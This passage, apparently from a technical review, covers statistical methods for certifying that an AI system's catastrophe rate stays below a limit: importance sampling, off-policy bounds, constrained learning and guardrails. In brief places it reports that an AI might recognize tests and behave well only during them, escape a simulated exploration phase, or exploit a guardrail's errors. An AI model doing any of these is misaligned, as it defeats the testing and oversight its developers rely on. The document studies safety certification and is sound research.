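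Capping the weights restores a maximum but biases the estimate. In the same task, capping had no effect until it reached the largest 1 per cent of weights, and then it made the results worse. For a nonnegative loss, capping can only lower the estimated risk, so an upper bound on the true risk has to add back what the cap removed.

All of this assumes the weights are known. Estimating them from data is as hard as estimating a probability density, which is difficult when each case has many features.

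### Costs work the same way

Cost-sensitive classification multiplies each error by its cost, so the largest cost sets the width of the loss range. For the fire alarm, a missed fire costs 3,000,000 kroner and a needless call 2,000, so the width is 3,000,000. The margin bound in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) multiplies its complexity term by the largest cost. Its other term, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) for n cases, contains no cost because the proof assumes that the cost-weighted losses lie between 0 and 1. To meet that assumption, the fire alarm's losses must be divided by 3,000,000, and converting the bound back to kroner then multiplies this term by 3,000,000 also.

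If cases have both a cost and an importance weight, the range depends on the largest product of the two. A high cost therefore widens the range less if the tests include high-cost cases more often than deployment does.

### Bounds from another policy's records

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and off-policy evaluation uses records from one policy to predict how another would perform. It weights each record by the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The weight is large when the old policy rarely took an action that the new one is likely to take.

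Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, ask how many records it takes to certify that at most a share u of requests will exceed a cost limit. Suppose there are K candidate policies, no weight exceeds W, and the one safe policy's true share is below u by a margin γ. For a family of problems with rare actions, they prove that the necessary number is, up to constants,

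W × u × ln(K/δ)/γ².

This assumes complete records. Some systems store a request's weight only if the request stayed within the limit, and store a zero if it exceeded the limit. These records don't show which action caused a failure, and u in the formula becomes 1 − u. For u = 1 per cent, this requires 99 times as many records. Storing the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares for each policy is enough to recover the better certificate.

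Even when the records are complete, large weights increase the number needed. With one candidate, W = 100 and no request above the limit, the empirical Bernstein bound needs about 86,000 records to certify at δ = 0.05 that at most 1 per cent of requests exceed the limit. Testing the new policy directly would take about 300 requests, with none above the limit.

If the old policy never took some action, its records contain no information about that action. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, point out that an unbiased estimate is then impossible, so they assume the worst possible outcome. In the running example, making this assumption for one case in a million would add 1 to the bound. Their method first estimates the whole distribution of outcomes. Converting an error in that distribution into an error in the mean multiplies the error by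 the outcome range.

Some recent bounds need no maximum weight, but they are lower bounds on average reward, and guarding against a catastrophe requires an upper bound on average loss. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, replace each weighted reward r with ln(1 + λr)/λ. With λ = 0.01, a weighted reward of 1,000 counts as about 240. Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, use a betting method instead. A huge weighted reward missing from the sample would only make the policy better than guaranteed, whereas a huge weighted loss missing from the sample would make it worse. Ryu and colleagues describe an upper bound for nonnegative quantities without a maximum as nontrivial and do not pursue one.

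A tester can turn a loss into a reward by subtracting it from B, but this also multiplies the random variation in the weights by B. With E[w²] = 10.8, as in the example above, and B = 1,000,000, the second-moment inequality gives a width of about 80,000.

*Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) allows heavier tails, requiring only that the weighted reward have a finite moment of order 1 + ε. The estimator's error then shrinks like n^(−ε/(1+ε)). As with other assumptions about tails, the records alone can't establish that this moment is finite.

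### Testing dangerous cases more often

The developers in the running example can choose their own test cases, so they can make the weights small where the loss is large. Suppose they know that catastrophes can occur only in one region, such as requests that involve deleting data, and that this region makes up 1 in 10,000 cases in deployment. If they sample every part of the region 1,000 times as often as it occurs in deployment, 10 per cent of the tests fall inside it. Each of those cases has a weight of 1/1,000, so a catastrophe has a weighted loss of 1,000 instead of 1,000,000. The other cases have losses of at most 1 and a weight of 1.11, so their weighted losses are at most 1.11.

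| How much more often tests visit the region | Share of tests in the region | Weighted catastrophe loss | Hoeffding width | Unavoidable part after 10,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed to reduce that part to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as deployment | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 12,239 | 300 | 3 million |
| 100 times | 1% | 10,000 | 122 | 3.0 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 1,000 | 12.2 | 0.30 | 3,000 |
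| 5,000 times | 50% | 200 | 2.4 | 0.06 | 600 |

When the region is sampled at 1,000 times its normal frequency, Hoeffding's width is about 12, still too large for the developers' goal. But if the weighted average is again 0.1 and no catastrophe occurs, the kl bound on the risk is about 0.57, and betting the maximum stake gives a bound of about 0.40. Both are below 1.1, so 10,000 tests are now enough.

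The earlier minimum of 299.5 still applies to tests drawn from the deployment distribution. The improvement here comes from knowing where catastrophes can occur.

The developers could also bound the risk inside and outside the region separately, then combine the two bounds using each part's known share of deployment. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compares these approaches. Weighting avoids dividing δ among the regions, but it requires known sampling probabilities and works poorly if a region is sampled too rarely. Separate bounds remain valid when the tester changes how tests are allocated during testing, as long as each change depends only on past results.

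### Bandit learning with catastrophes

The Alignment Forum post *Online Learning 2* applies the same idea to choosing a safe AI system. The idea is Jessica Taylor's. A learner must choose one of K "experts", each of which recommends an action for every input. During an exploration phase, the learner may try catastrophic recommendations because they are only simulated or reviewed by people. The learner then commits to one expert for deployment.

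An expert's payoff is its reward, between 0 and b, minus C/τ. Here C is the catastrophic risk of its recommendation, between 0 and 1, and τ is a very small tolerance for risk. The cost of a certain catastrophe is therefore 1/τ, which corresponds to B in the running example. To find an expert within ε of the best, a standard bandit algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to

K × (b + 1/τ)² × ln(1/δ)/ε².

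The post reduces this by using a guess about which inputs are dangerous. For each expert, the risk distribution q describes the inputs on which that expert causes catastrophes, in proportion to how much each input contributes to its total risk. The learner doesn't know q but has a guess, q̂, that gives every input at least 1/a times its probability under q, for some known number a. The learner draws one input from the deployment distribution to measure reward and another from q̂ to measure risk. It then uses the surrogate payoff

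reward − min(a(b + ε), weight × C/τ),

where the weight is the second input's deployment probability divided by its probability under q̂. The range is now b + a(b + ε), which doesn't involve τ. With b = ε = 1, a = 100 and 1/τ = 1,000,000, the formula requires about 25 million times fewer samples.

The cap doesn't cause the learner to accept a dangerous expert. Let D be an expert's expected penalty from catastrophes. If the guess were right, every weighted penalty would equal D. With the imperfect guess, each is at most aD. If D is at most b + ε, the cap therefore never applies, and the surrogate payoff is correct on average. If D is larger, the expected capped penalty is at least b + ε, so the expected surrogate payoff is at most −ε. The post assumes that at least one expert never causes a catastrophe, and that expert's payoff is at least zero. So if an expert's expected surrogate payoff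 is less than ε below the best, its D is at most b + ε and its surrogate payoff is correct on average.

A reader commented that the quadratic dependence on a should be avoidable, because the learner is looking for an expert with no catastrophes. The reply agreed that it was "almost certainly unnecessary" and suggested showing that the best experts' risk estimates are sub-Gaussian. This would help little, because a low mean barely reduces a two-sided variance proxy. Bernstein's inequality is more promising, because a nonnegative penalty with a low mean also has a low second moment relative to its range, which makes the dependence on a linear.

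The larger difficulty is finding a valid q̂, which must have a grain of truth for every expert and every input. The post acknowledges that such a guess may be very hard to obtain. If q̂ gives zero probability to an input on which some expert causes a catastrophe, no finite a is large enough. The learner must also know the deployment distribution, and exploration must be harmless. Exploration would not be harmless if the system could escape its simulation.

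### Importance sampling in practice

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, certify that a controlled machine will behave safely from a given set of starting conditions. Their method learns a region where failures seem likely, draws a share α of the tests from it, and draws the rest from the usual distribution of starting conditions. This "defensive mixture" keeps every weight at or below 1/(1 − α), even if the learned region is wrong. They apply an empirical Bernstein bound to the weighted failures.

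An experiment on a simulated quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, used a million tests, α = 0.15 and a one-in-a-million probability that the bound fails. Importance sampling gave an upper bound of 0.0138 on the aircraft's failure rate, compared with 0.0143 from ordinary sampling and the exact binomial method. The true rate was about 0.0137, so importance sampling removed most of the gap between the bound and the true rate. But failures this common also appear thousands of times in an ordinary sample of that size.

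In a simulated braking task, the bound's error fell roughly like 1/n, compared with 1/√n for ordinary sampling. This faster rate cannot continue indefinitely with a fixed mixture, because some tests will always end without a failure, which keeps the variance above zero.

The mixture also cannot lower the range in the developers' bound, since 1/(1 − α) is never below 1. If the developers in the running example used α = 0.5, a clean sample would give an empirical Bernstein bound of about 1,720, twice the 861 from ordinary tests. Their bound of 0.40 depends on the claim that no catastrophe can occur outside the region, a claim the defensive mixture does not require.

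For language models, the sampling process can be an altered version of the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, add a vector to a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. Such estimates matter because testing each question once can miss most of the questions that can produce harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful questions when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely token. When it answered each question 10,000 times, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, 74 per cent of the questions produced at least one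 harmful answer.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model by changing its weights, and test the method on events as rare as one in a billion. In their most easily checked setting, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for probabilities below 10⁻⁷. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95 per cent of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average across these events. The estimates come with no guaranteed upper limit.

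### Catastrophes outside the expected region

An importance-sampling estimate can look precise while missing most of the risk. Suppose a model can cause harm in two ways, with probabilities of one in a million and nine in a million. The altered model used for sampling produces the first kind in half of its answers, but the second only once in 100 million. In a set of 10,000 answers, about 5,000 show the first kind, all with the same tiny weight, and almost always none show the second. The estimate is then about one in a million, a tenth of the true probability. About one set in 10,000 does contain the second kind, which has a weight of 900 and raises the estimate to about 9 per cent. The estimator is unbiased only because of these rare sets.

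Yang and colleagues stress that the observed weights can't be used to certify coverage of failures that the sample didn't contain. The risk of missing failures is greatest when a search concentrates on whatever failure it finds first. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports tests of a commercial self-driving truck system in which two search methods found failures that ordinary sampling had missed. The more efficient method tended to find the same pattern of failure repeatedly.

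In the running example, suppose that catastrophes also occur outside the expected region, in 1 of every 100,000 deployment cases, which adds 10 to the risk. If the developers sample the region at 1,000 times its normal frequency, the tests include cases from outside it slightly less often than deployment does, and about 91 per cent of samples contain none of the catastrophes that occur there. If such a sample is otherwise clean, the developers would report a bound of about 0.40, far below the true risk. If they drew every test from the expected region, they could never discover the mistake.

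They can keep the guarantee by allowing for catastrophes outside the region, but the largest weighted loss is then 1.11 million. This raises the unavoidable part of the bound to about 333, which is worse than the 300 from ordinary tests. To do better, they need separate evidence for an upper limit on how often catastrophes occur outside the region. A limit of one in 100,000 deployment cases would give a bound of about 10, and meeting the goal of 1.1 would require a limit of about 7 in 10 million.

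For some software, a proof can provide that evidence. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines sampling with symbolic reasoning, which can prove that a program works for whole classes of inputs. If the proof covers everything except a region with probability w, only that region needs testing, and the required number of clean runs is multiplied by w. When w is one in a thousand, certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes about 3 million clean runs instead of 3 billion. In the running example, a proof that catastrophes occur only in the region of 1 in 10,000 cases would reduce the clean tests needed for a catastrophic part of 1 from 3 million to about 300, all inside the region.

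## Limiting the probability of catastrophe separately from ordinary loss

A single bound on the risk combines ordinary loss with loss from catastrophes. Ten thousand tests measure the ordinary loss to about a hundredth of a unit but leave hundreds of units of uncertainty about the loss from catastrophes. The developers can instead bound the two separately and set a limit on how often a catastrophe may happen.

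### A guarantee in two parts

The procedure has four steps:

1. Before testing, the developers define which outcomes count as catastrophes and work out the largest loss that any other outcome can cause.
2. They divide δ between two statements.
3. They bound the mean of the ordinary losses, using only the range of those losses.
4. They treat catastrophe as a yes-or-no event and bound its rate with the Clopper–Pearson method.

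If each statement in the running example is allowed a failure probability of 0.025, Hoeffding's inequality gives a width of 0.0136 for the ordinary loss, and the bound on the catastrophe rate is 0.000369. By the union bound, both statements hold together with probability at least 95 per cent.

The first statement lets the householder detect ordinary differences between the two fire alarms again. Neither alarm missed a fire, and their other losses are at most 2,000 kroner a night. With 10,000 nights of records, the width therefore falls from 36,700 kroner on the full range to 27, small enough to detect a difference of 180 kroner easily.

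The second statement does not reduce uncertainty about catastrophe. Multiplying the rate by 1,000,000 gives 369, which is worse than the kl bound of 300 because the rate is computed with only half of δ. Giving the rate a larger share of δ recovers most of the difference, since the width for ordinary loss is small at any reasonable confidence level.

| Share of δ for catastrophes | Share for ordinary loss | Width for ordinary loss | Bound on the catastrophe rate | Rate × B |
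|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.0136 | 0.000369 | 369 |
| 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0163 | 0.000310 | 310 |
| 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.0186 | 0.000302 | 302 |

Certifying a catastrophe rate of one in a million still takes about 3 million independent tests without a catastrophe. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that repeated runs of a robot on the same task are not independent samples of what it will do on new tasks. If some tasks always end in catastrophe, 200,000 clean runs split evenly across 200 tasks show only that fewer than about 1.5 per cent of tasks do.

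### Neyman–Pearson classification

Developers can also build the limit into training. A classifier that flags dangerous cases can miss a dangerous case or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. Neyman–Pearson classification minimizes one error rate while keeping the other below a limit α. Scott and Nowak (2005), in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, put the limit on false alarms but note that the classes can be switched. Switching them here applies the limit to misses.

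Their method considers every predictor whose miss rate in the sample is at most α + ε/2, and picks the one with the fewest false alarms. If all sample miss rates are within ε/2 of the true ones, the chosen predictor's true miss rate is at most α + ε. The best predictor that truly meets the limit also passes the sample check, so the chosen one cannot have more false alarms in the sample. For M predictors and n dangerous cases,

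ε = √(2 ln(2M/δ)/n).

The same formula, applied to the number of harmless cases, limits how far the false-alarm rate can exceed that of the best permitted predictor. With 65,536 predictors, Scott and Nowak's bound requires 1,409 cases, half of them dangerous, to reduce both tolerances to 0.2 with 80 per cent confidence.

The method is unsuitable for very small limits because the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. At δ = 0.05, a tolerance of one in a million would take about 30 trillion dangerous cases. The zero-failure bound would need about 14 million, but it requires accepting only predictors with no misses in the sample.

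A miss rate is a share of dangerous cases only, so it can be much higher than the catastrophe rate, which is a share of all cases. If 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous and every miss is a catastrophe, a miss rate of 1 per cent gives a catastrophe rate of one in a million. For a finished classifier, about 300 dangerous cases without a miss would be enough to certify that miss rate. Scott and Nowak's method needs no estimate of how common each class is, which they count as an advantage, but the developers need that estimate to convert a miss rate into a catastrophe rate.

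Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, offer a more practical method, the "umbrella algorithm". It works with any classifier that gives each case a score, where a high score means that the case looks harmless. The developers train on all the harmless cases and half of the dangerous ones, then score the other n dangerous cases. They use one of these n scores as the threshold and treat every case above it as harmless. The threshold is the lowest score for which

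P(at most j misses in n cases, if the miss rate is α) ≤ δ,

where j is the number of held-out dangerous cases that score higher.

This is the Clopper–Pearson condition for j misses, and it remains valid even though the data determine the threshold. If the scores vary continuously, some cutoff has a true miss rate of exactly α. The chosen threshold has a true miss rate above α only if it lies below that cutoff. In that case, at most j held-out scores lie above the cutoff, and the inequality limits the probability of this to at most δ.

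With no misses allowed, the condition becomes (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, as in the zero-failure bound. A limit of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence requires 59 held-out dangerous cases. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses the algorithm, but the version it prints searches down from the highest score and stops at the first valid threshold, which is always the highest score. That keeps the guarantee but causes unnecessary false alarms. With 1,000 held-out cases and both α and δ at 0.1, the correct threshold allows about 87 misses.

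In a simulation with 1,000 datasets, Tong and colleagues compared their umbrella algorithm with the common practice of choosing a threshold whose miss rate in the sample is at most 5 per cent. The true miss rate exceeded 5 per cent in about half of the datasets with the common practice, but stayed within that limit in at least 95 per cent of them with the umbrella algorithm.

They also applied the algorithm to forecasts of state-led mass killings, using 6,365 historical records, only 60 of which preceded a killing. For the best method, they suggest limiting missed killings to 20 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence, if analysts want a false-alarm rate of at most 40 per cent. With 30 killings held out, no threshold could have guaranteed a miss rate below about 7 per cent. The guarantee also assumes that the cases are independent, which is doubtful because historical records may share a country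 or a conflict.

### Constrained learning

Constrained learning handles limits on any number of expected losses. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, turn each limit into a price. With a limit c on the catastrophe rate, the developers minimize

ordinary loss + μ × (catastrophe rate − c),

where the price μ is at least zero. After each round of training, they raise μ if the rate in the sample exceeds c and lower it if the rate is below c.

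For any fixed μ, the minimum of this expression is no higher than the best ordinary loss achievable within the limit, because a predictor that meets the limit makes the second term zero or negative. Duality holds if some μ makes the two equal. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, the 2020 paper that introduced this framework, required convex losses and a convex class of predictors. Chamon and colleagues drop the convexity requirement for classification if the class is rich enough. If such a class contains a safe predictor and a risky one with lower ordinary loss, it also contains predictors that use the first on some inputs and the second on the rest. If no single input has positive probability, dividing the inputs in different ways achieves every weighted average of the two predictors' losses, so the achievable combinations of losses form a convex set.

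Their theorem allows the trained predictor to exceed its limit by an estimation error. One version of that error is the Rademacher complexity bound, which includes Hoeffding's width. If catastrophe is a yes-or-no event, B is only 1, but with 10,000 cases the width alone is 0.012, which is about 12,000 times a limit of one in a million. The theorem also assumes that losses change smoothly with the prediction, so the method trains on a smooth substitute for yes-or-no constraints.

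Chamon and colleagues trained an image classifier with a limit on its loss on deliberately altered images. An ordinary classifier correctly classified 85.4 per cent of normal images, but fewer than 15 per cent after changes of at most 1 per cent of the pixel range. The constrained classifier was considerably more robust, and it did better on normal images than one trained only on altered images. Training took two to five times as many passes through the data. The weight on the constraint rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5, so no fixed penalty would have reproduced this training.

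The guarantee doesn't necessarily apply to the final predictor. Chamon and colleagues prove that their algorithm meets the limits when it picks at random among the versions saved during training. If nine of ten versions never cause a catastrophe and the tenth causes one in every 100,000 cases, the average rate is one in a million, but the developers might deploy only the tenth.

Later work improves other parts of the theory. The 2021 guarantee includes an error that more data cannot remove, because a limited class only approximates the rich one. *AL-CoLe* (2025) adds a further penalty for exceeding the limits, and its gap from the best achievable loss can shrink towards zero as the sample grows. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, let the class grow with the sample and prove that the best achievable loss can then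 be learned exactly. But they show that without convexity, the dual solution determines only an average of the constrained risks over several near-optimal predictors. The sample size they require depends on the unknown distribution, so developers can't calculate it in advance.

### Checking the limit on fresh data

A separate test after training avoids these difficulties. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas et al., 2019) builds this test into the learning algorithm. Its "Seldonian" algorithms use part of the data to find a promising candidate and the rest to test it. The algorithm returns the candidate only if a confidence bound shows that it meets the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. The probability of returning a system that breaks the limit is at most δ, regardless of how the algorithm searched for the candidate.

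Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on the entrance-exam scores of about 43,000 Brazilian students. Standard methods for predicting later grades tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. The Seldonian versions kept the difference within a chosen limit and were slightly less accurate. That limit applied to an average over thousands of students. To limit the catastrophe rate to one in a million, the safety test would again need about 3 million cases without a catastrophe.

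*Learn then Test*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2021, extends the check to several settings of one system, such as how readily it refuses a request. For each setting, the developers test the hypothesis that it breaks the limit, and they may use any setting that passes. In one version, they fix the order of the tests in advance, for example from the most to the least cautious setting, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full δ, because the procedure approves an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the order passes by luck. All the tests can use the same 3 million cases. In one of the paper's experiments, the method set several thresholds of an image-segmentation system together to limit three kinds of error.

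Conformal risk control, by Angelopoulos and others in 2022, makes a weaker promise with less data. It assumes that the loss on each case never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. With n cases, it chooses the least cautious setting for which

(n × average loss + B)/(n + 1) ≤ limit.

The expected loss on the next case is then within the limit, averaged over possible samples. The formula adds one imaginary case with the maximum loss, much like Gaffke's bound. With 10,000 cases and B = 1,000,000, the left side can't fall below about 100. Meeting a limit of 1.1 with an average loss of 0.1 takes about a million clean cases, a third of what a 95 per cent guarantee needs. However, the result gives no confidence level for the setting chosen. In a test on images of gut polyps with a 10 per cent limit on missed tissue, the average share missed over many random splits of the data was just under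 10 per cent.

### Bounding harm case by case

All these methods limit an average over cases. A system could instead estimate the probability of harm before each action and refuse actions that are too dangerous. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that tests in advance are only spot checks and that an AI system might recognize a test and behave well while it lasts.

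*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) assumes a countable list of theories about the world, one of which is true. Each theory gives a probability of harm for every action in every context. The system starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it as data arrive. A simple average of the theories' harm probabilities could be too low if the true theory is in the minority, so the system should use the most cautious theory that is still plausible.

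Two theorems make "plausible" precise. In the one for independent, identically distributed data, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1 as data accumulates. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm therefore gives a valid upper bound on the probability of harm. The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough.

The other theorem allows the data to depend on earlier actions. As data arrive, the expected next value of one divided by the true theory's posterior probability is never higher than its current value. By the argument behind Ville's inequality, the true theory's posterior probability therefore stays above δ times its prior probability forever, with probability at least 1 − δ. The system keeps every theory whose posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of that theory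 and all more probable ones. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in this set, and the highest harm probability that any theory in the set assigns to an action is at least the true one, for every action at every time.

In the running example, the bound depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the developers consider four catastrophe rates equally likely before testing: zero, one in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. With δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0125. After 10,000 clean tests, the posterior probability of the 1 in 1,000 rate is about 0.00002, so the set excludes it. The posterior probability of the 1 in 10,000 rate is still about 0.16, so the set includes it and the bound on the catastrophic part is 100. This is below 299.5 only because the prior gives zero probability to every rate between 1 in 10,000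 and 1 in 1,000.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The reward from each arm depended on a hidden list of ten binary values, and all 1,024 possible lists were equally likely. The machine exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold, and an episode lasted at most 25 pulls. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to one, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimates were usually too low when α was large.

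When the limit applies to each action separately, the risk also accumulates over an episode. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with a harm probability of up to 0.1. If every action had that probability, 93 per cent of full-length episodes would end in an explosion.

The experiment was small enough to calculate the posterior exactly. For a realistic system, a neural network would have to approximate it, and Bengio and colleagues list the network's errors as an open problem, including the chance that an agent learns to exploit them. One of them, introducing the paper in the Alignment Forum post *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent*, agrees that obtaining a Bayesian oracle is the hard part. The true theory must also have a positive prior probability, and the developers need a lower limit on that probability to choose α.

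### Where to draw the line

In the running example, no loss lies between 1 and 1,000,000, so it is obvious which losses are catastrophes. Real losses often fall in between. Suppose a missed fire sometimes burns out only one room, at a cost of 50,000 kroner. If the householder counts this as an ordinary loss, the width after 10,000 nights grows from 27 to 679 kroner, which is too wide to reveal the 180-kroner difference between the alarms. If the householder counts it as a catastrophe, any conversion to expected cost assigns a burnt room the cost of a whole house.

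A third level avoids both problems. After 10,000 nights without a missed fire, and with δ = 0.05 split equally among the three statements, the bound is about 20 kroner a night for room fires and 1,228 for house fires, while the width for false alarms is 29. Adding more levels gives each statement a smaller share of δ, but this loosens the bounds only slightly. The most severe level still accounts for most of the total. Tong and colleagues describe a similar extension for classifiers, with separate limits on misclassifying a dangerous cancer and a less dangerous one. The developers have to fix the levels before testing, since otherwise they could change the boundaries after seeing an inconvenient loss.

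### Fixed limits or expected cost

Scott and Nowak defend fixed limits by arguing that some costs are hard to state objectively, such as the cost of a missed tumour relative to an unnecessary referral. They recommend that users set whichever they can justify, a cost or a limit. For example, the operator of a network-intrusion detector may not know what an attack would cost but does know how many alerts the staff can examine.

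A fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe can lead to poor choices when the losses are known. Under a limit of one in a million, a system with an ordinary loss of 0.9 and a catastrophe rate of exactly one in a million passes with a risk of about 1.9, while a system with an ordinary loss of 0.1 and a rate of 1.1 in a million fails with a lower risk of about 1.2. Making catastrophes rarer than the limit requires doesn't improve a system's result, and the limit stays the same if B doubles.

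The multiplier μ from constrained learning makes the two approaches comparable. If relaxing the limit by one in a million would lower the ordinary loss by 0.5, the limit implies a loss of 500,000 for a catastrophe. Developers who believe the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000,000 should then tighten the limit. When nobody can agree on that loss, μ at least shows what value a proposed limit implies.

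### After a failed test

If a catastrophe occurs during the final test, the system fails. The developers can then use the test dataset for training, but they need fresh cases to test the repaired system.

Using fresh data for each attempt is not enough to keep the overall chance of passing an unsafe system within δ. If the developers make five attempts at δ = 0.05, each with a system whose catastrophe rate is just above the limit, the chance that at least one passes is about 23 per cent. They can keep this chance within δ by allotting half of δ to the first attempt, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. For a limit of one in a million, the first attempt then needs about 3.7 million tests without a catastrophe, and each later attempt needs about 0.7 million more than the one before.
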